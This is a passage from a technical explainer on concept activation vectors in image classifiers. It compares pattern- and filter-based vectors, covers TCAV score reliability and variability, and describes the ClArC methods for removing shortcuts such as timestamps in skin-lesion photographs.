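They also tested removing a concept. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, and trained a model to recognise blond hair. They added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Subtracting the activation along the ordinary timestamp vector helped only slightly on test images with timestamps and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the orthogonal vector, the model did well on both.

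The co-occurrence formula may explain this. The ordinary timestamp vector contains 0.4 times the shift for a white box. If a tenth of the people have blond hair, it also contains about 0.84 times the shift for blond hair, which the model is supposed to recognise. Making the timestamp vector orthogonal to the "blond hair" vector keeps the subtraction from removing that information, whether or not the new vector matches the timestamp's true shift.

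Erogullari and colleagues did not measure how much alignment with the true concept directions is lost. They used AUC as a proxy for alignment, which can mislead here too. In the example with a ruler shift of (2, 2), replacing the pattern-CAV with the filter increases the AUC from 0.93 to 0.97 but also increases the angular error from 27 to 34 degrees.

The alignment depends on whether the true shifts are orthogonal. In the original example they are, and the pattern-CAV is 45 degrees off for band-aids and 14 degrees off for rulers. Turning both vectors by the same amount until they are at right angles leaves each 15 degrees off, a clear improvement overall. But if the true shifts are 45 degrees apart, the errors of any two orthogonal vectors add up to at least 45 degrees. Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer with many more features than concepts has room for orthogonal vectors, but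 the true shifts in a trained network may still not be orthogonal. For instance, smiling raises the cheeks, so "smiling" and "high cheekbones" may well have overlapping shifts.

Orthogonality, like cosine similarity, depends on the features' units. The shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the first feature becomes ten times larger, they are only 11 degrees apart. The penalty would then force them away from their correct directions, so the CAVs are no longer equivariant under feature scaling. Regressing on all the attribute labels at once would avoid this. Erogullari and colleagues already had the labels needed to do so, but they compared their vectors only with CAVs computed separately for each attribute.

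### When the concept has no single shift

So far we have assumed that adding the concept always moves the activation in the same way. In a convolutional layer, however, the shift depends on where the concept appears in the image. If stripes on the left shift the activation by (1, 0) and stripes on the right shift it by (0, 1), the average shift over examples split evenly between the sides is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from both. With 64 separate positions, the average would be 83 degrees from each shift. Concept sensitivity then estimates the average effect of adding stripes at a random position, which can hide that a model responds only to stripes on the left.

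Nicolson and colleagues show this dependence on location by rearranging a CAV's entries into the layer's grid and computing the vector's length at each position. CAVs from examples with the concept on one side had lengths near zero on the other. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", among other classes, the TCAV score was high for stripes on the left, but the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from that of random CAVs. An analyst can therefore test whether the model's predictions depend on a concept's location by using separate CAVs for different positions.

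The positions in the example set can also be unbalanced by accident. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate but changed this concentration only slightly, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly.

A concept's effect can depend on other concepts as well. Suppose a band-aid shifts the activation by $s_0$ in photographs without a ruler and by $s_1$ in those with one. The difference of means becomes

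$$\Delta = (1-q_+)\,s_0 + q_+\,s_1 + (q_+ - q_-)\,d .$$

Balancing removes the last term but leaves a mixture of the two shifts. If half of the photographs have a ruler and the shifts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel, and the analyst might conclude that the network does not represent band-aids. Computing separate vectors for photographs with and without a ruler reveals the difference.

Even if a concept has a single shift at one layer, it usually does not have one at the next. Many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Adding 1 to a feature before this step raises the result by 1 if the feature was at 2, by 0.5 if it was at −0.5, and not at all if it was at −2. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a fixed shift at one layer produces the same fixed, non-zero shift at a later layer for every possible activation only if the function between the layers is the sum of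 a linear function and one that repeats exactly with each step along the shift. They think real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

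## How closely do these vectors match known concept directions?

In experiments by Pahde and colleagues, pattern-CAVs were closer than filter-CAVs to the ground-truth concept direction, but filter-CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The size of the pattern-CAVs' advantage is hard to interpret because the ground truth is itself a difference between activations, which is what a pattern-CAV estimates.

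### Three datasets with a controlled concept

Measuring how a concept changes an activation requires the same image with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues therefore chose concepts they could add or remove themselves.

ISIC2019 is a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. The researchers added a timestamp to 1 per cent of its roughly 4,500 melanoma images, or about 45 images. The Pediatric Bone Age dataset has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sort into five age ranges. Here the concept was brightness, which the researchers raised in 20 per cent of the images from the 92-to-137-month range. Unlike a timestamp, brightness has no particular location in the image.

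Both concepts, timestamps and brightness, are shortcuts, since they help predict the class in the training data but have nothing to do with cancer or age. VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, learned to use both. Its accuracy fell from 82 per cent on clean skin images to 28 per cent when every image had a timestamp, and from 78 to 50 per cent when every X-ray was brighter. The network must therefore represent both concepts in some form.

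The FunnyBirds program generates pictures of birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Pahde and colleagues used it to create ten classes, each defined by a single part. Four classes have yellow beaks of different shapes, and six have wings of a particular shape and colour. All other parts vary at random, so the defining part is the only valid clue to the class. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images.

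They fine-tuned seven convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2. They did not use ResNet50 for the bird data. Some of the tests also include transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### One direction for each pair of images

If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the versions of image $i$ with and without the concept, the ground-truth concept direction is

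$$h_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-) .$$

To remove a defining part from a bird, Pahde and colleagues replace it with a randomly chosen alternative, such as a yellow beak of another shape. They then measure the alignment of a CAV $h$ by averaging its cosine similarity to the directions from all $n$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{alignment}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h_i \rVert} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}\cdot r , \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert} .$$

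The second form shows that no CAV's alignment can exceed the length of $r$, the average of the ground-truth directions after scaling each to length 1. In the earlier example of stripes that cause different shifts on the left and right of an image, the maximum would be 0.71.

The random replacements set a limit of this kind for the birds. Suppose that a network represents the different versions of a beak by vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Each ground-truth direction is then the defining beak's vector minus the vector of one replacement. With $k$ equally likely replacements, the highest possible alignment is

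$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\right)} ,$$

which is 0.82 for three replacements and approaches 0.71 for many. A CAV for a beak could therefore match the average shift perfectly and still have an alignment of only 0.75 or so. The limit is the same for every CAV at a given layer, so it doesn't affect which one is better. Dividing each alignment by the length of $r$ would remove the limit and make the values easier to interpret.

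### Alignment and separability by layer

The pattern-CAV had significantly higher alignment than the SVM's vector at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM's vector had higher separability (AUC). Pahde and colleagues found the same trends for lasso, ridge and logistic regression, and after each block of layers in the other convolutional networks.

This alignment is an average over image pairs for one fitted vector, so a standard error over those pairs doesn't measure how much the vector would change if it were fitted to different examples. But chance is unlikely to explain a difference that appears in so many networks and on three quite different datasets.

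The result also agrees with the theory. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) accordingly gives each concept separate directions for encoding and reading out, so a filter's low alignment is a problem only when someone uses it as an encoding direction.

Pahde and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the largest absolute entries in each timestamp CAV. The top neurons of the pattern-CAV mainly responded to timestamps, while those of every filter included some that responded to unrelated things, as expected if the filters use those neurons to cancel distractors. The top neurons also made up a larger share of the pattern-CAV, but this is weak evidence about which vector is more accurate, because the shares depend on the features' units.

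### Do distractors and scale explain the gap?

Pahde and colleagues checked whether the problems in their simulations also occur in trained networks. In VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, they compared each entry of a CAV with the matching entry of the ground-truth direction, and plotted the absolute difference against the feature's variance. Features with a higher variance had larger errors for filters, but not for pattern-CAVs.

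With uncorrelated features, the Fisher filter gives the most variable ones too little weight, so its error is large if the concept also shifts those features a lot. Pattern-CAVs don't show the same trend, which is evidence against the explanation that features with large values have large entries and so large absolute errors, whatever the method. The sampling error of pattern-CAVs also grows with a feature's standard deviation, so the lack of a trend suggests that this error was fairly small here.

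To check for correlated distractors, they computed the first principal component of the activations without the concept and measured its cosine similarity to the CAVs. This component is the direction in which activations vary most for reasons other than the concept, so a filter should have low similarity to it. In the simulation with a distractor at 45 degrees, the cosine similarity to the distractor is 0.71 for the concept's direction and 0.32 for the filter.

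A low cosine similarity between a filter and a distractor does not by itself show that the filter is suppressing the distractor, because two random directions in a layer with 512 features typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04. The ground-truth direction is a better comparison. If adding the concept moves activations partly along the main distractor and the filter has little weight in that direction, the filter probably excludes some of the signal to reduce noise.

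### Centring and rescaling the activations

Pahde and colleagues then tested whether it would help to preprocess the activations by centring (subtracting each feature's average), max-scaling (dividing each feature by its maximum), or both. Rescaling improved the alignment of filters at the last convolutional layer of VGG16, for both timestamps and brightness. The pattern-CAV still aligned better than the filters under every kind of preprocessing.

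Centring should not change either vector, because the offset absorbs any constant, though it can change a filter slightly in programs that also penalise the offset. Rescaling may have improved the filters by making the penalty apply more equally to all features, or it may have raised the alignment just by changing the units.

The earlier example with two uncorrelated features shows how much the units can affect cosine similarity. When the concept's shift is (10, 1) and the filter is (0.1, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.20. Dividing the first feature by ten changes both vectors to (1, 1) and raises it to 1. To separate the two causes, one would have to convert all the vectors back to the original units before comparing them.

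In general, the pattern-CAV's alignment stays exactly the same after preprocessing only if one converts the vector back to the original units, though Pahde and colleagues call the alignment invariant to preprocessing.

### Few examples and wrong labels

In a further test, Pahde and colleagues gradually reduced the number of timestamped images used to compute the CAVs, with activations taken from the penultimate layer of VGG16. The pattern-CAV remained closer to the ground truth than the filters did.

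This doesn't mean that the pattern-CAV is accurate with few examples. Suppose there are $n$ images with the concept and far more without it. Let $v$ be the within-class variance, summed over all features, divided by the squared length of the concept's shift. In a layer with many features, the sampling error is nearly at right angles to the shift, so the cosine similarity between the pattern-CAV and the average shift is roughly

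$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v/n}} .$$

For $v = 25$, this is 0.97 with 400 examples, 0.77 with 36 and 0.51 with 9. The training split, with 80 per cent of the data, would contain about 36 timestamped images. The true value of $v$ differs between layers and concepts, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the error can grow.

Pahde and colleagues also labelled a growing proportion of clean images as if they had a timestamp. The alignment of the filters fell rapidly, but that of the pattern-CAV stayed high. For the pattern-CAV, the reason is simple. If a fraction $p$ of the positive examples are really clean images, and these are similar on average to the negative examples, then the difference of means becomes

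$$\bigl[(1-p)\,\mu_+ + p\,\mu_-\bigr] - \mu_- = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-) .$$

The vector keeps its direction but gets shorter. This makes it more sensitive to sampling error, because the signal shrinks while the noise stays about the same. With $v = 25$ and 36 positive examples, 30 per cent of them mislabelled, the cosine similarity would fall from 0.77 to about 0.64.

The filters' rapid decline probably comes from the small number of timestamped images. Training fits the classifier to put each mislabelled image on the side its label indicates, which is often possible only by giving weight to accidental details of that image. With enough data, the Fisher filter also keeps its direction under random label errors if both groups have the same covariance, because the errors then increase the variance within the positive group only along the difference of means.

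Real labelling errors are often not random. If an annotator mistakes rulers for timestamps, the positive examples will contain more rulers than the negative ones, and part of the ruler's shift will enter the pattern-CAV. Automatic labelling may have the same problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, including two that use CAVs. They ran the methods that need such labels with correct labels and again with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which regions influenced the model's predictions. SpRAy had difficulty when features were complex or one group was very small. Images it puts in the wrong cluster are likely to have something in common with the others there, so its errors may bias a difference of means in a way random errors would not.

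### Directions found without labels

Pahde and colleagues compared the timestamp CAVs with directions from CRAFT, a method that looks for concepts without concept labels. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, with no negative values in the weights or directions. The best CRAFT direction had higher alignment than the SVM's vector but lower alignment than the pattern-CAV.

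The comparison favors CRAFT, because its "best" direction is the one closest to the ground truth. An analyst who doesn't know the ground truth would have to inspect the directions and guess which one represents timestamps, and there might not be one. However, CRAFT's directions are non-negative, so they cannot represent a concept that lowers some features. If the concept's shift were (1, −1), the closest non-negative direction would be (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

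An unsupervised method was able to beat the SVM, which is some evidence that the examples contained enough information about the direction and that the SVM lost part of that information by optimising separability.

### Does the measure favour the pattern-CAV?

The average of the ground-truth directions over $n$ matched pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\bigr] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^-) ,$$

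which is a difference of means. If someone computed a pattern-CAV from the test pairs, it would be exactly the average shift that it is supposed to match. One could therefore object that the test defines the correct answer as a difference of means and then finds that a difference of means is the most correct.

The average shift only approximately maximises the alignment measure, because the measure scales every pair's shift to length 1, while an average gives more weight to longer shifts. For example, if one pair has a shift of (1, 0) and another has (0, 3), their average, (0.5, 1.5), has an alignment of 0.63, while the vector (1, 1) has an alignment of 0.71. Still, the measure is generally much closer to what the pattern-CAV estimates than to what a classifier optimises.

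Pahde and colleagues chose the definition because concept sensitivity requires a vector that describes how the activation moves. The measure favours the pattern-CAV for the same reason. Anyone who rejects the definition would need to explain what else the vector should represent.

The outcome was also not guaranteed, since the CAVs came from unpaired images. The pattern-CAV could have been inaccurate because of sampling error, especially with so few timestamps, or because timestamps co-occur with melanoma. All the images with a timestamp show melanomas, compared with only about 18 per cent of the whole collection. Suppose that the negative examples came from the whole collection, a timestamp shifted the activation by (1, 0) and melanoma shifted it by (0, 1). The pattern-CAV would then be (1, 0.82), and its cosine similarity to the timestamp's shift would be only 0.77. The matched pairs would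 reveal this error, because both images in a pair show the same lesion. Taking the negative examples from the melanoma class would avoid it.

In these experiments, averages over unpaired images came closer to the concept's measured shifts than classifier weights did. Alignment doesn't measure how much the remaining errors matter, because it counts errors in all features, including those that don't affect the output. If the concept's shift and the gradient are both (1, 0), a CAV of (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the shift but gives the correct sensitivity of 1. A CAV with much higher alignment could give the wrong sensitivity if its error were in a feature that strongly affects the output.

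### Evidence that does not depend on the definition

A more independent test would compare outputs instead of activations. For each pair, one can measure how much the output changes when the image gains the concept, $f(x_i^+) - f(x_i^-)$, and check whether the concept sensitivity predicts this change. Because a filter has no natural length, the fairest comparison would use only the signs or rankings of the predictions across images. Large changes would still cause errors, since the gradient only approximates the effect of small ones. But neither kind of CAV would have an advantage by definition, and errors in features that don't affect the output would not count.

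The bird images allow a simpler version of this test, because a network has to use the defining parts to classify them correctly (the next section gives the results). Correcting a model also provides evidence, since one can compare its accuracy on images with the shortcut before and after the correction.

Pahde and colleagues set the concept's direction themselves in their simulations, so they did not need to estimate it from pairs. However, the simulated conditions were ideal for a difference of means.

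*Probing the Probes* (2025) evaluates CAVs without using differences between activations. Its measures include how well a CAV locates the concept in an image and how well it holds up when the images are altered. It finds that a classifier's accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether its CAV represents the intended concept, and that classifiers designed to take the image's layout into account do better. These measures can reveal when a CAV for "band-aid" responds to the surrounding skin instead. They are less useful for choosing between a filter and a pattern, because locating a concept is a form of detection. The filter in the band-aid example would score very well on them, even though it is 45 degrees away from the concept direction.

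A single vector may also match individual examples poorly, even if it is right on average. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimated, separately for each context, which direction in activation space most promotes words related to a concept. A direction transferred to another context achieved only 10 to 40 per cent of the alignment of that context's own best direction, and in early layers the average was below 10 per cent. The paper defines the best direction by its effect on the output, which makes that direction closer to a gradient than to the shift that occurs when an input gains a concept. The shifts could be more consistent. For image classifiers, the length of $r$ would measure how consistent they are, and anyone with matched pairs can compute it.

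## How do these vectors change the results of concept testing?

An error in a CAV's direction can make a model look sensitive to a concept it doesn't use, or understate how much it relies on a concept. In tests where they knew the right answer, Pahde and colleagues found both errors with filter-CAVs but not with pattern-CAVs. It is less clear how often such errors change the conclusions about ordinary models, partly because the usual score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity.

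### From sensitivities to a score

Kim and colleagues invented CAVs for a method called Testing with CAVs (TCAV), which asks whether a concept matters to a whole class of images. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute a CAV for stripes from striped and random images.
2. Run photographs of zebras through the network and compute the gradient of the "zebra" output for each one, at the layer where the CAV was fitted.
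3. Take the dot product of each gradient with the CAV, which gives one concept sensitivity per photograph.
4. Count the fraction of photographs with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

If four photographs have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 suggests that adding stripes would raise the "zebra" output for almost every photograph, and a score near 0 suggests that doing so would lower it for almost every photograph.

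Any vector has a TCAV score, even one computed from two sets of random images, so the analyst needs a baseline. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. With random sets, both orders are equally likely, so the scores of many random CAVs average 0.5. A single random CAV can still score far from 0.5. If the head is linear, for example, every image has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the score is almost always 0 or 1.

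Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, using new random images as negative examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. To limit false positives, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses (here two).

This test can pass most meaningless concepts if the concept examples stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" examples are random images, both sets are the same size, the head is linear and the CAV is the difference of means. By chance, the average of the fixed examples will lie somewhat to one side along the gradient, which biases all 500 vectors the same way. The average score is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of 5 per cent before the correction,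 any average below about 0.45 or above 0.55 is significant, so about 90 per cent of these meaningless concepts would pass.

Random CAVs provide a better baseline if the analyst also replaces the concept examples with random ones and measures how often a random "concept" produces an average score as extreme as the real concept's. In this example, an average of 0.9 would be unremarkable, because one in five random concepts would have an average at least as far from 0.5.

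Neither comparison can detect a vector that is consistently wrong. A filter that cancels the same distractor in every run will give consistent scores.

### A model that ignores the concept

Pahde and colleagues first tested a model that they knew to be insensitive to the concept. The linear model separates class A from class B using two features with weights of (1, −1). Some class A examples contain a concept that shifts the activation along (1, 1), which raises both features equally and leaves the output unchanged. The researchers added a distractor, rotated it through 180 degrees, and computed CAVs from class A examples with and without the concept. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, but the filter-CAV's sensitivity changed with the angle.

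The Fisher filter shows how this happens. The table uses the same variances as the earlier rotation example (1 for the distractor and 0.5 for the independent noise in each feature). Each filter is scaled so that its entries add up to 2.

| What the distractor changes | Filter-CAV | Sensitivity with the filter | Sensitivity with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features equally | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
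| Only the first feature | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | 0 |
| The features in opposite directions | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second feature | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | 0 |

When the distractor changes only the first feature, the filter relies more on the second, which has a negative weight in the model, so the analyst would conclude that the concept lowers the output for every example. If the distractor changed only the second feature, the analyst would conclude that the concept raises it for every example.

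The test is hard because the gradient is at right angles to the concept's shift, so the slightest error in the CAV determines the sign. If the gradient were 30 degrees from the shift, a CAV would have to be more than 60 degrees off to get the sign wrong. But in a layer with thousands of features, the gradient may be nearly at right angles to the shift even if the model uses the concept. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, an error of 6 degrees in the wrong direction is enough to flip the sign.

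The TCAV score would not have shown the pattern-CAV's success clearly. Pahde and colleagues plotted the sensitivity itself and equated zero with a score of 0.5. However, the score counts only positive sensitivities, so it is 0 if all of them are exactly zero. Schnoor and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV* that a consistently negative influence would get the same score. In practice, sampling error would make the pattern-CAV's sensitivity slightly positive or negative. Because this model is linear, the score would then be 1 or 0, and only the average over many new samples would be close to 0.5.

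### Birds with one defining part

The FunnyBirds images allow the opposite test, because the networks have to use each class's defining part. Pahde and colleagues computed CAVs for these parts at the last convolutional layer and measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5, counting larger distances as better, up to the maximum of 0.5. They computed every CAV 500 times from different random subsets and ran t-tests at the 5 per cent level with a Bonferroni correction. With a few exceptions, the scores differed significantly from 0.5 for every type of CAV, so significance did not distinguish the methods.

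Averaged over the ten classes, pattern-CAVs reached the full distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filter-CAVs did not fully reflect these networks' dependence on the parts. On ResNet18, every type of CAV reached 0.5.

To explain these results, Pahde and colleagues drew sensitivity maps. They multiplied the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and displayed the products at the matching places in the image. The sum of the map is the concept sensitivity. The maps for pattern-CAVs were positive at the defining part. The maps for filter-CAVs also had noise elsewhere, and with VGG16, the negative noise outweighed the wing's positive contribution in some images of birds with a defining wing.

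A small amount of noise at each position can give the sensitivity the wrong sign, because the noise adds up over the image. Suppose that a part covers 4 of the 196 positions in VGG16's last convolutional grid and contributes 1 at each. If the other 192 positions contribute independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 4.2. The sensitivity would then have the wrong sign in about one image in six.

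In ResNet18, sensitivity was positive at all 49 positions for every type of CAV. Pahde and colleagues conclude that noise in irrelevant regions matters less in this network, and they saw similar behaviour in ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100.

ResNet18's architecture suggests another explanation for its perfect distances. After its last block, the network only averages each channel over the grid and applies a linear layer. The gradient there is the same at every position and for every image, so in any single run, even a random vector would almost always score 0 or 1. If Pahde and colleagues took the activations at that point, the perfect distances are not evidence that any of the vectors is right. EfficientNet-B0 ends in a similar way, but its filter-CAVs had lower distances. The explanation therefore holds only if the EfficientNet-B0 activations came from before the last nonlinearity, or if the signs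 of the directional derivatives varied between runs.

After the researchers tuned the filter-CAVs' settings on validation data, most of the filter-CAVs were more than 90 per cent accurate on unseen images. As in the simulations, detecting the concept well did not guarantee a correct direction.

The distance from 0.5 is also a flawed measure, because a vector that is consistently wrong does well on it. Adding the defining part should raise the output for its class, so the right score is 1. A CAV with a negative sensitivity for every image would score 0 and have the maximum distance of 0.5, while one with the right sign for 70 per cent of the images would have a distance of only 0.2. The maps suggest that the pattern-CAVs had the right sign, but the score itself would have shown this more directly. Another option would be to count how often a CAV's sensitivity has the same sign as the one computed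 from the ground-truth direction.

Filter-CAVs can give accurate scores. Kim and colleagues built a dataset for which the correct answer was approximately known, and the scores from their classifier-based CAVs closely matched it.

### Scores that more data does not settle

Using more random examples makes a CAV more stable, but its TCAV score may vary as much as before. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* tested this on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The researchers computed 50 CAVs for each sample size, from 10 to 300 random examples. The variance of the vectors fell as the theory predicts, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same in most settings.

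The researchers attribute this mainly to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity would be close to zero even with unlimited data. A more precise CAV makes the sensitivity of such an input fluctuate less, but the fluctuations still cross zero. The sensitivities of inputs with similar gradients also tend to change sign together, because they share the same CAV. If the sensitivities of 40 per cent of a class changed sign together and the rest were always positive, the score would jump between 0.6 and 1.

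*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* therefore recommends dividing a fixed number of random images among several runs and averaging the scores. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average is $1/s$ times that of a single run.

Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing the data makes each CAV noisier and biases the average score towards 0.5. For example, if an input's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero for a CAV computed from all the data, that CAV gives the right sign with probability 0.98. Dividing the data into five parts multiplies each CAV's variance by five, so the sensitivity is 0.89 standard errors above zero and the probability falls to 0.81.

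Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the data for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right) .$$

Here $m$ is the number of tested images, $S(x_i)$ is the sensitivity of image $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, which measures how much it would vary if the analyst drew new examples for the CAV. The function $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below $z$. The number $\kappa$ sets how sharply the count changes around zero:

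- With $\kappa = 1$, a sensitivity two standard errors above zero counts as 0.98, and one a tenth of a standard error above zero counts as 0.54 instead of 1. If the errors are Gaussian and the analyst has no prior expectation about the sensitivity, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.
- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score is the same as for an average over $s$ smaller CAVs, and under the Gaussian model the variance is never larger. For a neutral input, it is about a third smaller.
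- As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

The standard error is easy to compute for a pattern-CAV. Take the dot product of the image's gradient with the activation of every example used to compute the CAV. The sensitivity is the average of these products for the concept examples minus their average for the others. Its standard error is

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{v_+}{n_+} + \frac{v_-}{n_-}} ,$$

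where $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the variances of the products in the two groups and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples. The ratio $S/\tau$ is therefore the statistic of an ordinary t-test for two groups with unequal variances. It does not depend on the units of the features, and the analyst needs neither repeated runs nor the full covariance matrix.

This score measures how certain the sign of the sensitivity is, not how large the effect is. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 gives a score of almost 1, although the concept may barely change the output. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities instead of their signs. Averaging the sensitivities to full-length pattern-CAVs would do this.

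Choosing $\kappa = 1$ does not make an exactly neutral input's contribution to the score converge either. The ratio $S/\tau$ has a variance of 1 at any sample size, so the contribution is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is one twelfth, compared with a quarter for the ordinary count, and more data does not reduce it.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, using only pattern-CAVs. They drew 250 new sets of examples for each combination of ten attributes, ten species and three sample sizes. The ordinary score varied the most, and α-TCAV with the smaller $\kappa$ varied the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit was a better account of the uncertainty.

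Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a difference of means over all the photographs partly represents species, a bias that smoothing cannot correct. The researchers therefore computed a second, balanced reference vector by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. For some combinations of attribute and species, the two reference vectors gave considerably different fractions of positive sensitivities. With larger samples, the error of some smoothed scores relative to the balanced reference grew slightly, because less random noise remained to hide the bias.

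### Do mean-based vectors lead to different conclusions?

*FastCAV* compares mean-based vectors with SVM vectors in ordinary image classifiers, where the right answer is unknown. A FastCAV points in the same direction as the difference of means, so the comparison also applies to pattern-CAVs. For each concept, the researchers used 60 example images and 30 sets of 60 random images. Computing a FastCAV was 46 times faster on average than fitting an SVM.

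FastCAV and the SVM mostly led to the same conclusions. In GoogLeNet, for example, both showed that polka dots and stripes were more important than zigzags for the class "ladybug", particularly in later layers. FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs. A related method that finds concepts automatically ranked stripes as the most important concept for "lionfish" with either vector (the TCAV score was 0.78 with FastCAV and 0.73 with the SVM).

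The vectors were also fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90 in the models where the researchers could compute both. One reason is that these layers have more than 100,000 features but the SVM was trained on only 120 examples, so most of the examples help determine its boundary, which brings its vector closer to the difference of means. The vectors may be less similar in smaller layers or with more examples. The remaining angles of 26 to 36 degrees could still change the sign of a sensitivity when the gradient is almost at right angles to the concept's shift.

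FastCAV vectors from different random sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for SVM vectors. This is good evidence that vectors computed by averaging are more repeatable. However, the similarity overstates their accuracy, because all 30 vectors for a concept use the same concept images and so share the sampling error from those images.

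A rough calculation can correct for this. Suppose that both groups contribute equally to the sampling error and that the layer has many features. If $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between vectors from different random sets, the cosine similarity between one of these vectors and the one that unlimited data would give is about

$$\sqrt{2\rho - 1} .$$

The estimated cosine is 0.81 for $\rho = 0.83$ but only 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees, for $\rho = 0.60$. It would be higher if the concept images varied less than the random ones. The estimate accounts only for sampling error, not for bias from distractors that are more common in one of the groups.

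*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends the difference of means to analysts who need a stable vector, because it varied least for a given amount of computing time. The paper does not test which method gives the most accurate conclusions, and it predicts that such comparisons would be difficult without a known ground truth.

Other ways of making scores more stable do not determine which vector to use. *GCAV* combines the CAVs from several layers into one, which reduces the variance of the TCAV scores and makes them more consistent between layers. But a concept can have different effects at different layers (see the section on feature scaling), so more consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate.

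### Scores that someone can manipulate

An analyst's choice of negative examples can influence the result, deliberately or not. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated an attack that changes a CAV to push the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. They tested it on a ResNet18 trained to classify small photographs. The attack works directly on the network's internal representation and is meant as a worst case, since a real attacker would also have to find images that produce the desired vector.

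Using averages does not remove this weakness, because the difference of means depends directly on the average of the negative examples. Anyone who can choose those examples freely can move the vector. Schnoor and colleagues did not test whether filter-CAVs or pattern-CAVs are easier to manipulate. Readers of a TCAV analysis can check for the problem with either type if the analyst publishes the negative examples and repeats the test with negatives from other sources.

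## How are these vectors used to correct a model?

An analyst who has a CAV for a shortcut, such as the timestamps in the skin images, can use it to stop a model from relying on that shortcut. The analyst can either remove the vector's direction from the activations or fine-tune the model until its output no longer changes along that direction. Both methods depend on the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations, so they should work better with a pattern-CAV than with a filter-CAV. In experiments they usually did, but the advantage ranged from none to very large.

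### The ClArC methods

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of correction methods built on CAVs. Delzer and Bender describe three of them in their reproducibility study. Each starts with a CAV $h$, here scaled to length 1, computed from images with and without the shortcut. Both sets of images should come from the same class, because otherwise the vector would also contain part of the difference between the classes.

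Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) adds a step after the chosen layer that changes every activation $a$ to

$$a' = a - \bigl(h \cdot (a - z)\bigr)\,h ,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same projection onto $h$ as an average clean image. In the band-aid example, the CAV is (1, 0) and the clean average is (2.5, 2.5). The bright photographs without and with a band-aid, (5, 5) and (7, 5), both become (2.5, 5), so the later layers cannot tell them apart. If the model already classifies clean images correctly, it may need no further training.

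Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the average of the images with the shortcut as $z$, so the later layers receive every image as if it contained the shortcut. The model would then tend to put every image in the class associated with the shortcut, so the analyst has to fine-tune the later layers.

Both methods affect every image, including clean ones, and every class. If a valid feature also moves activations along $h$, the model loses part of that feature. A shortcut for one class may also be good evidence for another, but a projection cannot remove it for only the first.

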